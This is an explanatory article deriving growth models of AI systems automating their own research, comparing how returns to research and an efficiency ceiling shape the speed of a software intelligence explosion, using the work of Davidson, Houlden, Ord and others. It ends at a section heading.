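# Mathematical models of self-improving AI software with returns that fall toward an efficiency ceiling

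## How self-improving AI software is modelled

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. AI companies already use their own systems for much of their programming and some of their experimental work, and the leading companies aim to automate the rest. Economists and AI researchers study what might follow using growth models, which are equations that relate the speed of research to the number of researchers, their equipment and the difficulty of the remaining problems. Economists developed these models for whole economies, and in the past few years a small group of researchers has adapted them to AI software.

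*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses "software" to mean nearly everything in an AI system apart from the chips: the design of the network, the algorithm that trains it, the choice of data, the fine-tuning afterwards and the tools around the finished model. AI also improves when companies buy more chips or engineers design better ones, but most of these models hold computing power fixed, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once on machines it already owns, whereas new chips have to be manufactured. If software alone could keep progress accelerating, limits on chip production would not prevent the acceleration.

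*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in a company at full automation, when AI has replaced all its human researchers. The company runs a population of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. They discover a method that lets the next model do the same work with half the computation, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. This larger workforce finds the next improvement and grows again. The paper estimates that one leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands.

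The growing difficulty of the work counteracts the growth of the workforce. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes, such as training runs, that take months regardless of the number of researchers. The basic model centres on diminishing returns, treats computing power crudely as fixed, and leaves out the last two frictions.

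### Where the approach came from

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" (Yudkowsky's 2013 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes the argument in full). Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) put a version of this argument into equations, with a feedback loop that runs through hardware. A fixed yearly budget buys AI researchers, a larger research community makes computing power cheaper more quickly, and cheaper computing power lets the budget buy more researchers. In these equations, the research community becomes infinitely large at a finite date, about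 11 years after the start with the spending in his example.

The equation that most people now use comes from a 1995 model of research and economic growth by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. Yudkowsky later posed the AI question in similar terms, as one about the returns on reinvesting thinking in better thinking. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it leads to more. He called for formal return curves but did not settle on one. In 2019 Aghion, Jones and Jones put AI in the place of human researchers in an economic growth model and found that income could become infinite in finite time. Work on AI software has since gone back to the Jones equation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which criticises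 this practice, calls the equation the benchmark in its survey of a "still-too-small literature". Because the literature is so small, separate signs of agreement may come from the same people. Davidson and Eth, for example, whose papers use the equation, are also among the 22 signatories above.

### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the model in three lines:

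dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the software level, and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research input, which combines the labour of researchers, L, with computing power for experiments, C. The constants a, b, c and d fix the units and the starting speed. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the three Greek exponents, not on these constants.

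The meaning of the exponents depends on the unit used to measure S. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. Many improvements do something else, such as making the AI think faster or reason better. They count such an improvement as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as twice as many copies would, though they acknowledge that this conversion is speculative. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the narrower reading, in which the model tracks only computational efficiency, and concludes that it describes a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since an AI company could also choose to spend research effort on smarter systems.

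**λ (lambda)** measures the loss from duplicated effort. Two people searching a house for lost keys take more than half the time one person would, because they look in some of the same drawers. If λ were 1, doubling the research input would double the pace of progress. With λ at 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden choose, doubling the input multiplies the pace by about 1.5, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 4. They say they know of no good evidence for the number.

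**β (beta)** measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β at 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the percentage gain from the same research effort by about 16 per cent. If β were zero, constant research effort would produce constant percentage growth.

The β of human research may not carry over to AI. Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why ideas get harder to find. The first is the burden of knowledge, which means that young scientists must learn more and more before they reach the frontier. An AI that can absorb far more than a person might escape this. The second is that the best ideas have already been found, and Aghion and colleagues point out that a more capable researcher does not replenish the supply. Users of the model still need a value for β, so they take it from data on human research and adjust it.

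**α (alpha)** is the share of labour, as opposed to computing power, in research input. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers while the chips for experiments stay the same raises research input about 1.4 times. In the formula, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, a strong assumption that Davidson and Houlden flag as important.

α and λ affect software growth only through their product, the parallel-labour exponent **p = λα**. Doubling the number of AI researchers overnight would multiply the pace of progress by 2^p. With the values above, p is 0.3, so the pace would rise by 23 per cent. Davidson and Houlden use the same values to model AI replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies would duplicate one another's work, so they multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking causes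 no duplication and is limited only by the shortage of computing power, so it multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together these give a speed-up of about 15.

Only the third line, L = d·S, is specific to AI. In Jones's setting the researchers are people, and better technology does not directly create more of them. A fixed number of researchers therefore makes ever slower percentage progress, and steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. Economists call such growth semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces it, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. After full automation, better software directly adds research labour, which improves the software further. Without this feedback, nothing in the equations could accelerate by itself.

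### What one doubling does to the next

Let the pace of progress be the percentage growth rate of S, that is, (dS/dt)/S. Dividing the first line by S turns S^(1−β) into S^(−β). Putting d·S in place of L adds a factor S^(λα), or S^p. Computing power stays fixed, so it disappears into the constant, and what remains is

pace = constant × S^(p−β)

The two exponents pull in opposite directions. More software means more researchers, which raises the pace by the power p; more software also means harder problems, which lowers it by the power β. Everything depends on which of the two is larger, and the usual way to express that is their ratio, the returns to research:

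r = p/β = λα/β

Because β equals p/r, the exponent k = p − β equals p(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^k, so each doubling time is the previous one divided by 2^k.

Researchers can also look for the ratio r in historical data, where it is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. In the earlier case of human researchers, whose number does not depend on S, solving the first line for a given history of labour shows that S^β grows in proportion to the sum of L^p over time, once the starting level has become negligible. If there had been twice as many researchers at every date, the sum would be 2^p times as large and S would be 2^(p/β) times as large, which is r extra doublings.

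The threshold is 1 because, after full automation, each doubling of software is also a doubling of research labour. If r is above 1, a doubling of labour eventually produces more than one further doubling. If r is below 1, it produces less than one, and labour grows too slowly to keep up with the increasing difficulty of the problems. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a simpler version of the model, without experiments, in which α is 1 and r is λ/β. It calls the outcome above the threshold "foom" and the outcome below it "fizzle", labels borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

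The exponent p determines how sharply the pace of progress changes, but not which side of the threshold the loop falls on. At r = 2.5, progress accelerates whatever p is, but software must double about 11 times for the pace to double if p is 0.15, and fewer than three times if p is 0.6.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition using elasticities. The elasticity of an output to an input is the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by one per cent. The paper multiplies the elasticities along each path by which better software affects the next software improvement, then adds the results for all the paths. The model above has two paths. Software affects its own further improvement directly, with elasticity 1−β because problems get harder, and through the enlarged AI workforce, with elasticity λα.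 Progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1, which happens exactly when λα exceeds β.

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that this establishes only that a feedback loop exists. The loop can be complete and still too weak to cause an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or a necessary input runs short. Full automation is therefore not enough to guarantee an explosion, which also depends on the size of r.

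A warning about letters is in order for anyone who reads the original papers. Ord writes the whole loop as dA/dt = kA^r, so his r is the exponent on the software level itself, which corresponds to 1 + p(1−1/r) in the notation used here. A loop with r = 2.5 and p = 0.3 has an r of only 1.18 in his. The two quantities coincide at exactly 1, where growth is exponential on either definition, and this makes them easy to confuse. Here r always means the ratio λα/β. (Ord's k is a speed constant and Yudkowsky's is the number of new neutrons per neutron; neither is the k above.)

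### Growth when returns stay constant

Suppose r never changes. Let software start at S = 1, and let T0 be the time a doubling takes at the starting pace. The law of motion becomes

dS/dt = (ln 2/T0) · S^(1+k)

which has three kinds of solution.

If **r is above 1**, k is positive and growth is hyperbolic:

S(t) = (1 − t/t*)^(−1/k), where t* = T0/(k·ln 2)

As t approaches t*, the bracket shrinks to zero and S goes to infinity. The date t* is finite because each doubling of S takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a finite total time, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never passes 2.

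If **r equals 1**, k is zero and the two effects cancel. Growth is exponential, S(t) = 2^(t/T0), and every doubling takes the same time, T0.

If **r is below 1**, k is negative. Writing m for its size without the minus sign, the solution is

S(t) = (1 + m·ln 2·t/T0)^(1/m)

In this case, software improves as a power of time. It still improves without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

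The table compares four values of r, with p at 0.3 throughout. Times are in units of T0.

| r | Change in pace at each doubling | Time to 10 doublings | Time to 20 doublings | Time to 40 doublings | Date of infinity, t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −19% | 34 | 303 | about 19,700 | never |
| 1 | none | 10 | 20 | 40 | never |
| 1.2 | +3.5% | 8.5 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 28.9 |
| 2.5 | +13% | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.96 | 8.0 |

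Over the first ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, r = 1 and r = 1.2 give only slightly different results, even though growth continues steadily forever at r = 1 and reaches infinity in a finite time at r = 1.2. The difference becomes large later, as the gain grows toward a millionfold at about twenty doublings and beyond. Disagreement about whether r is a little above or a little below 1 therefore has modest consequences for the first thousandfold gain and enormous ones after it, provided that r stays constant.

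The table also shows that a "fizzle" can begin with rapid progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and their median guess is that full automation makes progress eight times faster at first, so T0 is about 11 days. Even at r = 0.5, the first ten doublings would take only a little over a year, mostly because of this initial speed-up. The next ten would take more than eight years.

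### Working through r = 2.5

With r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, β is 0.12 and k is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.18. Each doubling raises the pace by 13 per cent, and the pace itself doubles after every five or six doublings. The formula gives t* = T0/(0.18 × 0.693), about 8 first doubling times. (Someone who adds the doubling times one by one, with the pace fixed within each, gets 8.5; the formula lets the pace rise smoothly.)

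With T0 at 11 days, the software level in the model becomes infinite about 91 days after full automation. It reaches a thousand times its starting level after 65 days and a million times after 84. The fortieth doubling, which brings it to about a trillion times its starting level, comes about 15 hours before the end. The infinitely many doublings after the hundredth all happen in the last 30 seconds.

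For every r above 1, the pace of progress at time t, relative to its starting value, is t*/(t* − t). The pace has doubled when half the time to t* has passed, and it is ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time and a hundred times after 99 per cent. Chan and colleagues calculate from one set of historical estimates that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared. If their calculation uses the same law and counts from the start of the loop, the model would reach infinite software only about two months later. So close to that point, the model is near the limit of where it can be trusted, and the tenfold figure deserves some caution.

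Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. By the hundredth doubling, the same chips would have to do the work of about 10^30 times as many researchers as at the start, and those researchers would have to propose, test and install improvements in fractions of a second. Solomonoff remarked of his own equations that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations break down as one approaches them. Ord takes the date t* as a sign that some process the model leaves out must take over before then. The obvious candidate is a ceiling on how good software can get on given hardware, and adding one to the model removes the infinity.

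The hyperbola may still be useful before that point. Exponential growth describes the early stage of many processes that later level off, and Ord argues that hyperbolic growth could do the same for self-improving AI software. If the limits lie many orders of magnitude above the starting level, the curve might fit for only a few weeks and still cover most of the gain. Whether it does depends on r staying above 1 for most of the way, which can only be determined empirically.

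Ord's main mathematical point is that the infinity also depends on the exact shape of the equation. The loop can be written as dS/dt = f(S). Near a given level S, each further unit of software takes a time 1/f(S), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(S) from the starting level upwards. Software reaches infinity at a finite date only if that integral is finite, as it is for f(S) = S^(1+k) with k above zero. If f(S) = S·ln S, the integral is infinite, and software grows doubly exponentially, which is faster than any exponential, but remains finite at every date. Each doubling of software raises the proportional growth rate by a fixed percentage in the power-law model, but by a fixed amount, and so a shrinking percentage, in the logarithmic one.

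Aghion and colleagues call growth "Type I" if its rate rises without bound while output stays finite, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite in finite time. In the Jones equation with constant exponents, all accelerating growth is Type II. Economists tend to dismiss borderline cases because they require an exponent to take one precise value. Ord replies that this reasoning assumes a power law, and nobody has good evidence that the power law holds over dozens of doublings. Assuming a constant r is a simplification, and Davidson and Houlden instead let r fall from its starting value with every doubling.

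## What happens when returns fall steadily to zero

Feedback loops with r above 1 exist outside AI, and none has run to infinity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give the human population as an example. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, 140 years to double from 800 million to 1.6 billion, and only 40 years to reach 6.4 billion from half that number in 2000. More people meant more farmers, but also more people who might invent a better way to farm. In any such system, Davidson and colleagues argue, r eventually drops below 1, for example near a physical limit, so accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve. (Population growth has in fact slowed since the 1960s, though mainly because families had fewer children.)

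A modeller needs a rule for how r falls to draw the S-curve for AI software. Davidson and Houlden use a very simple one, subtracting the same amount from r each time software doubles. They choose the amount so that r is zero when software reaches the ceiling.

### The rule in whole doublings

Let D be the number of software doublings between full automation and the ceiling, and r0 the value of r at the start. The amount to subtract is then r0/D, and after i doublings

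r = r0 · (1 − i/D)

The time that each doubling takes follows from the one before it:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

This is the relation from the constant-returns model, with r updated at every step. The first doubling time, T0, is again three months divided by the initial speed-up, f. The model's inputs are therefore r0, p, D and f.

With their median values of r0 = 1.2, p = 0.3 and f = 8, and with D at 88 (the conversion is explained below), the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or 11.4 days. Since r is 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the second doubling takes 3.4 per cent less time, about 11 days. By then r has dropped by 0.0136, so the third doubling saves slightly less time. After 15 doublings r has fallen just below 1, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

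As r falls, the exponent p stays the same and β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, rises. Because β equals p/r, a straight-line fall in r makes β rise slowly at first and steeply near the end. With the median values, β starts at 0.25, where a doubling of software reduces the gain from a given research effort by 16 per cent. Halfway to the ceiling, β is 0.5 and the reduction is 29 per cent. Nine-tenths of the way there, β is 2.5 and the reduction is 82 per cent.

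Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative. Other shapes of decline change the results, but a straight line has a large practical advantage because the model can be solved exactly with calculus.

### The exact solution

Davidson and Houlden run their rule on a computer, one doubling at a time. The derivation below, which is not from their paper, treats software as improving continuously, so x, the number of doublings since the start, can take any value between 0 and D.

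Let v(x) be the speed of progress after x doublings, relative to the speed at the start. In the constant-returns model each doubling of software multiplies the speed by 2^k, where k = p(1 − 1/r). Over a very small step the same holds with the current value of r, so the slope of log₂ v is

d(log₂ v)/dx = p(1 − 1/r(x)) = p − (p/r0) · 1/(1 − x/D)

The integral of the first term from 0 to x is px. For the second term, the integral of 1/(1 − x/D) is −D·ln(1 − x/D), and so

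log₂ v = px + (pD/r0) · ln(1 − x/D)

Raising 2 to both sides gives the speed itself:

v(x) = 2^(px) · (1 − x/D)^q, where q = pD·ln 2/r0

The factor 2^(px) is the boost from extra research labour, and it would apply unchanged if improvements never got harder to find. The factor (1 − x/D)^q is the whole of the growing difficulty. Near the start it is almost the same as 2^(−βx) with the starting value of β, which is why the model at first behaves as though r were constant. Near the ceiling it goes to zero and takes the speed with it. Written for the software level S, the law of motion is

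dS/dt = (ln 2/T0) · S^(1+p) · (1 − log₂ S/D)^q

**The peak.** Speed stops rising when the slope of log₂ v is zero, which happens when r(x) = 1. Since r(x) is r0(1 − x/D), the peak comes after

x = D(1 − 1/r0) doublings

if r0 is above 1. If r0 is 1 or less, speed is highest at the very start. At the peak 1 − x/D equals 1/r0, and putting this into the formula for v gives

peak speed = 2^(pD[1 − (1 + ln r0)/r0]) times the starting speed

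The expression in square brackets depends only on r0. It is 0 at r0 = 1, 0.015 at 1.2, 0.063 at 1.5, 0.15 at 2 and 0.23 at 2.5. For values just above 1 it is roughly half the square of r0 − 1, so a small margin above the threshold adds hardly any speed. The product pD multiplies the bracket, so doubling p or D squares the peak, raising it from 8 times the starting speed to 64 times, for example.

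**The return to the starting speed.** After the peak, speed falls, and at some point software is again improving only as fast as it did just after full automation. Call the fraction of the distance covered by then z. Setting log₂ v to zero at x = zD and dividing by pD leaves z + ln(1 − z)/r0 = 0, or

z = 1 − e^(−r0·z)

This equation can't be solved for z with ordinary algebra, but a few rounds of trial and error find the value. When r0 is 1.2, z is 0.31, and when r0 is 2.5, z is 0.89. The fraction z doesn't depend on p or D, though both affect how high the speed goes between the start and the end, and D sets how many doublings z represents.

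The same equation describes the simplest textbook model of an epidemic. There, z is the share of the population that ever catches a disease whose first patient infects r0 others on average, and the number of people ill at once peaks when a share 1 − 1/r0 has caught it. That number corresponds exactly to log₂ v. The disease runs short of people to infect just as research runs short of improvements to find, and momentum carries both well past the point where the loop stops sustaining itself. For r0 a little above 1, about half the doublings made above the starting speed come after the peak.

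The time needed for x doublings is T0 multiplied by the integral of 1/v from 0 to x. Close to the ceiling, the labour factor barely changes and 1/v grows like (1 − x/D)^(−q). The integral up to D is finite only if q is below 1, so if q is 1 or more, software keeps approaching the ceiling but never reaches it. This happens when D is at least about 1.44·r0/p, which is only 12 doublings when r0 is 2.5 and p is 0.3. Across all the ranges that Davidson and Houlden allow for their inputs, with D measured in software doublings, the smallest possible q is about 1.4, so software never reaches the ceiling anywhere in those ranges.

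Their recursion, by contrast, does nominally reach the ceiling, because each step is a full doubling. With r0 = 2.5 and the other values as above, the 88th and last doubling takes about 3,500 years, so the two results agree for practical purposes.

### How many doublings away the ceiling is

Everything so far depends on D, and its value of 88 is converted from an estimate by Davidson and Houlden in a different unit. They measure the distance in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the AI that achieves full automation, with a midpoint of 11. Effective compute for training AI has recently risen about tenfold a year, so they treat 11 OOMs as 11 years of overall AI progress.

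The model counts software doublings. Under its assumptions, software doubles four times a year and provides half of overall progress, while growing computing power provides the other half. A year of overall progress is therefore equivalent to eight software doublings, and 11 years to 88.

A footnote in the same paper describes the conversion as four doublings of effective compute per year, which taken literally would put D at only 44. The simulations cannot be using that rate. Ten years of overall progress is 80 software doublings, and at four a year even the most distant ceiling in the range, 16 years away, would allow only 64. No run could then make ten years of progress, yet Davidson and Houlden report that 18 per cent of their runs do so within one year. At eight doublings a year, D ranges from 48 to 128, so runs with a distant ceiling can reach 80.

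The two figures probably describe the same year in different units. Davidson and Houlden estimate that one doubling of training efficiency equals about two doublings of software. They count the ability to train a better model with the same chips as between 1.2 and 2 doublings of parallel copies, and add half a doubling because the company can also run that model on less computing power. Four doublings of effective compute are then about eight doublings of software. They use the same conversion elsewhere to turn a six-month doubling time for training efficiency into a three-month one for software.

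The figure of 88 is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. It rounds a tenfold rise up from 3.3 doublings to four, and converting the 11 OOMs strictly gives about 73 software doublings. Peak speed depends exponentially on D, so the choice matters a lot when r0 is high. At r0 = 2.5 and p = 0.3, speed peaks at about 8 times its starting value if D is 44, 35 times if D is 73, and 72 times if D is 88. At r0 = 1.2, the same three distances give peaks of 1.14, 1.25 and 1.31 times the starting value, so the choice makes little difference.

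Measuring progress in software doublings raises a deeper worry. Eighty-eight doublings are equivalent to running 3 × 10^26 times as many copies, although effective compute has risen by a factor of only 10^11. Most of the difference has to come from smarter AI. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that a million-fold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. A million-fold rise is six years of progress, or 48 software doublings. The extra copies account for 10 of these. The faster thinking doubles the pace of research when α is 0.5, which is equivalent to a little over 3 more doublings at p = 0.3. The remaining 35 or so must come from greater capability. The model assumes that this capability keeps speeding up research as reliably as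 more copies would, all the way to the ceiling, and no experiment has tested anything like this.

The distance to the ceiling, D, also limits the total gain after full automation, whatever the other inputs are. Software alone therefore cannot deliver more years of overall progress than that distance allows. This is why Davidson and Houlden conclude that 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 OOMs of room for improvement or a new paradigm that advances AI without large increases in effective compute.

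### Three starting values compared

The table shows three loops that differ only in r0, with p = 0.3, D = 88, f = 8 and a first doubling time of 0.375 months. Speeds are relative to the speed just after full automation, which is eight times the recent pace of software progress. Elapsed times come from integrating 1/v numerically.

| | r0 = 0.7 | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 1 (at the start) | 1.3 | 72 |
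| Doublings before the peak | 0 | 15 | 53 |
| Time of the peak | 0 | 4.6 months | 3.3 months |
| Doublings before return to starting speed | 0 | 28 | 79 |
| Time of that return | 0 | 8.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Doublings in the first year | 14 | 35 | 82 |
| Same, in years of overall progress | 1.7 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| Speed at the end of the first year | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Davidson and Houlden's whole-doubling recursion gives slightly higher numbers than the smooth version, because it uses the value of r at the start of each doubling for the whole doubling. For r0 = 2.5 it gives a peak of about 76 after three and a half months. Its first-year totals are about 14.3, 35.5 and 83.3 doublings, compared with 13.8, 34.8 and 82.4 in the smooth version. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

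If **r0 = 0.7**, progress slows from the first day. The first 10 doublings take six and a half months, by which time speed has fallen to a third of its starting value, and the rest of the year adds only four more. The ceiling causes little of this slowdown. If r stayed at 0.7 forever, speed after 10 doublings would be 41 per cent of its starting value instead of 34. The company gets an initial jump in speed, which then wears off. At the end of the year, software is still improving 1.6 times as fast as it recently has, and the pace returns to the recent one only after about 17 doublings, which take 19 or 20 months. During the first year, AI makes 1.7 years of overall progress without any growth in computing power.

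When r0 = 1.2, the doubling time hardly changes. It starts at 11.4 days, shortens to 8.7 at the peak, and returns to 11.4 after 28 doublings, when software is about 200 million times its starting level. Over those eight or nine months, progress would look like ordinary exponential growth at eight to ten times the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden describe their median case similarly, with progress speeding up at first and then slowing after training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude. In the smooth solution, progress starts to slow a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after just under two orders of magnitude of improvement.

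The pace rises by only three-tenths, even though r starts above the threshold of 1, because r starts at only 1.2 and begins falling immediately. Over the 15 doublings in which the loop accelerates, r averages 1.1, and at that value the pace would take about 37 doublings to double.

**With r0 = 2.5**, the first ten doublings take 5.8 initial doubling times, compared with 5.7 when r stays at 2.5. For the first two months, this loop looks the same as one heading for infinity. On day 91, when software becomes infinite in the constant-returns model, software here has doubled about 25 times and is improving at roughly 15 times its starting speed. The speed peaks on about day 100, after 53 doublings. It stays above ten times its starting value for only about 20 days, during which 52 of the 88 doublings happen.

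The slowdown is just as abrupt. By day 130 software is improving no faster than it did on the first day, with fewer than ten doublings left. The rest of the year, nearly eight months, adds about four. By the end of the year software is improving at less than half the pace of recent years, because almost all the possible improvements have been found. Davidson and Houlden note that a higher starting r also makes r fall faster. In this example r takes three months to fall from 2.5 to 1.8, then about 17 days to fall from 1.8 to 0.4.

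At the peak, software doubles every 3.8 hours. Ord observes that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, which is how long one full round of the loop takes, shrinks toward zero. With a ceiling, growth never becomes infinite, so this condition no longer applies. But a round measured in hours would still be extraordinarily fast for an AI company that has to train its new models, and the equations don't rule it out. The peak of 72 should therefore count as the least reliable number in the table. The first-year total is more reliable, since even much slower growth in the middle would leave time to get most of the way to the ceiling.

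Davidson and Houlden rate the exponent p as less important than their other inputs, although it strongly affects the peak. Log₂ v is proportional to p, so at r0 = 2.5 cutting p from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the peak from 72 to about 8, and raising it to 0.6 lifts the peak above 5,000. The number of doublings in the first year is 81 or 82 in all three cases, because a loop with r0 this high covers most of the distance to the ceiling within a year however sharply it accelerates. So p matters little for how much progress a year brings, but it matters a great deal for how much time people have to react while the fastest part is under way. At p = 0.15 the peak comes after about six and a half months, compared with 3.3 months at p = 0.3, and the approach to it is far more gradual.

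### Reading the type of growth from the inputs

The solution shows what kind of growth a loop will have without the need to simulate it. If r0 is below 1, growth comes in a brief burst, and speed halves after roughly r0/(p(1 − r0)) doublings, or somewhat sooner because r keeps falling. For r0 = 0.7 and p = 0.3, this approximation gives eight doublings and the exact solution gives seven.

If r0 is above 1, work out

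B = pD · [1 − (1 + ln r0)/r0]

which is the number of times the speed itself doubles before the peak. When B is below 1, speed never reaches twice its starting value, and the loop grows at a fast but nearly constant exponential rate over a fraction z of the distance to the ceiling. When B is above 3 or so, speed rises at least eightfold and the curve follows a hyperbola for much of the way up, although it bends over before the date of infinity. Between the two the acceleration is noticeable but modest.

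With p = 0.3 and D = 88, B passes 1 when r0 is about 1.36 and passes 3 when r0 is about 1.8. These thresholds depend on pD, which ranges from about 7 to 77 under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. Even at the top of that range, a loop with their median returns, r0 = 1.2, peaks at only 2.2 times its starting speed, so its growth stays close to exponential throughout the range. With r0 = 2.5, the peak speed depends much more on pD. The loop speeds up by a factor of 3.2 at the bottom of the range, which few people would call an explosion, and by a factor of about 250,000 at the top, where the model is surely no longer realistic.

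Behavior also changes gradually across the boundary at r0 = 1. A loop that starts at exactly 1 slows down from the outset, but its speed halves only after 22 doublings, a gain of about four million times. A loop that starts at 0.9 reaches half speed after 15 doublings. Loops that start slightly below and slightly above the threshold are hard to tell apart for most of the first year.

The initial speed-up f appears only in T0, so it changes how long the process takes but not the sequence of relative speeds, the position of the peak or the type of growth. Davidson and Houlden note that if f is twice as large, the whole process happens twice as fast and the maximum pace is twice as high.

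However, f has a large effect on the outcome over a fixed period such as a year. The next table gives the number of software doublings in the first year after full automation at the lower bound, median and upper bound used for f.

| | f = 2 | f = 8 | f = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 = 0.7 | 6 | 14 | 23 |
| r0 = 1.2 | 9 | 35 | 52 |
| r0 = 2.5 | 25 | 82 | 84 |

With r0 at 0.7, multiplying the initial speed by sixteen gives less than four times the progress, because the later doublings are much slower. With r0 at 2.5, raising the initial speed from 8 to 32 adds almost nothing because the loop has already reached the ceiling, while lowering it from 8 to 2 removes more than two-thirds of the gain.

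That last figure is low partly because the count starts at full automation. At f = 2, the loop with r0 = 2.5 does not peak until the fourteenth month, so its first year contains only the slow early part. Davidson and Houlden ask whether any one-year period contains a given amount of progress. The fastest twelve months of the same loop begin about four months after full automation and contain about 74 doublings, or more than nine years of overall progress.

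## Other ways to model the ceiling

The peak speed of 72 in the last section depends on r falling by the same amount with every doubling. Davidson and Houlden give two alternatives. Returns might worsen while software is still far from the ceiling, for instance because further improvements require computational experiments too large for the company to run. Or returns might stay near their starting value until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

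All these possibilities fit into the same equation. Whatever rule governs r, the speed v after x doublings is

log₂ v = p · ∫ (1 − 1/r) dx, integrated from 0 to x

Each doubling at r = 2.5 adds 0.18 to log₂ v. The peak of v depends on how many doublings pass before r drops to 1, and on how far above 1 r stays until then. The comparisons below are not from the papers. They change only the rule for r, and keep r0 at 2.5, p at 0.3, D at 88 and the first doubling time at 11.4 days.

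### Constant returns up to a hard cap

The simplest rule keeps r at 2.5 for all 88 doublings and then stops progress completely. Speed follows the hyperbola of the constant-returns model until the ceiling, so it peaks at 2^(0.18 × 88), or about 59,000, times the starting speed. At that peak, software doubles every 17 seconds. It reaches the ceiling on day 91, about two minutes before the model without a ceiling would reach infinity.

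Davidson and Houlden's own optimistic alternative is only slightly gentler. In it, r stays at 2.5 for the first 80 doublings, then falls linearly to zero over the last eight, about one order of magnitude of effective compute. The peak is then about 32,000.

No company could train new models that fast, but 59,000 is one end of the range the equations allow for a single set of inputs.

### Earlier and later decline

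A family of curves connects the hard cap to the straight line and extends beyond it:

r = r0 · (1 − x/D)^m

When m is 1, this is the straight line. When m is above 1, r falls fastest at the start and is low by the middle. When m is below 1, r stays high for longer and drops steeply near the end, and as m approaches zero the curve approaches the hard cap. If r started at 2.5, then halfway to the ceiling it is 0.63 when m is 2, 1.25 when m is 1, and 1.77 when m is 0.5.

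The integral is no harder than before. For any m other than 1,

log₂ v = px − (pD/r0) · [(1 − x/D)^(1−m) − 1]/(m − 1)

and the speed peaks when r reaches 1, after D(1 − r0^(−1/m)) doublings. The height of the peak takes a neat form in three cases:

- m = 2: log₂ of the peak is pD · (1 − 1/√r0)²
- m = 0.5: log₂ of the peak is pD · (1 − 1/r0)²
- hard cap: log₂ of the peak is pD · (1 − 1/r0)

With r0 = 2.5, the factor that multiplies pD is 0.135 for m = 2, 0.233 for the straight line, 0.36 for m = 0.5 and 0.6 for the hard cap. The peak, as a multiple of the starting speed, is 2 raised to the power of this product. Because pD is 26.4, small differences in the factor produce large differences in the peak. The peak is about 12 times the starting speed for m = 2, 72 times for the straight line, 730 times for m = 0.5 and 59,000 times for the hard cap.

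The curves also end differently. With m = 2, software improvement is back to its starting speed after 53 doublings, the same point at which the straight-line version reaches its peak. The two points coincide for every r0 above 1, regardless of p and D. Improvement then slows so much that software completes only about five of the remaining 35 doublings by the end of the first year. Progress would fade for months while most of the theoretical room for improvement was still there. With m = 0.5, software is still improving at 39 times its starting speed when it reaches the ceiling on about day 96, so an observer inside the company would see little warning.

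### Damping the growth rate

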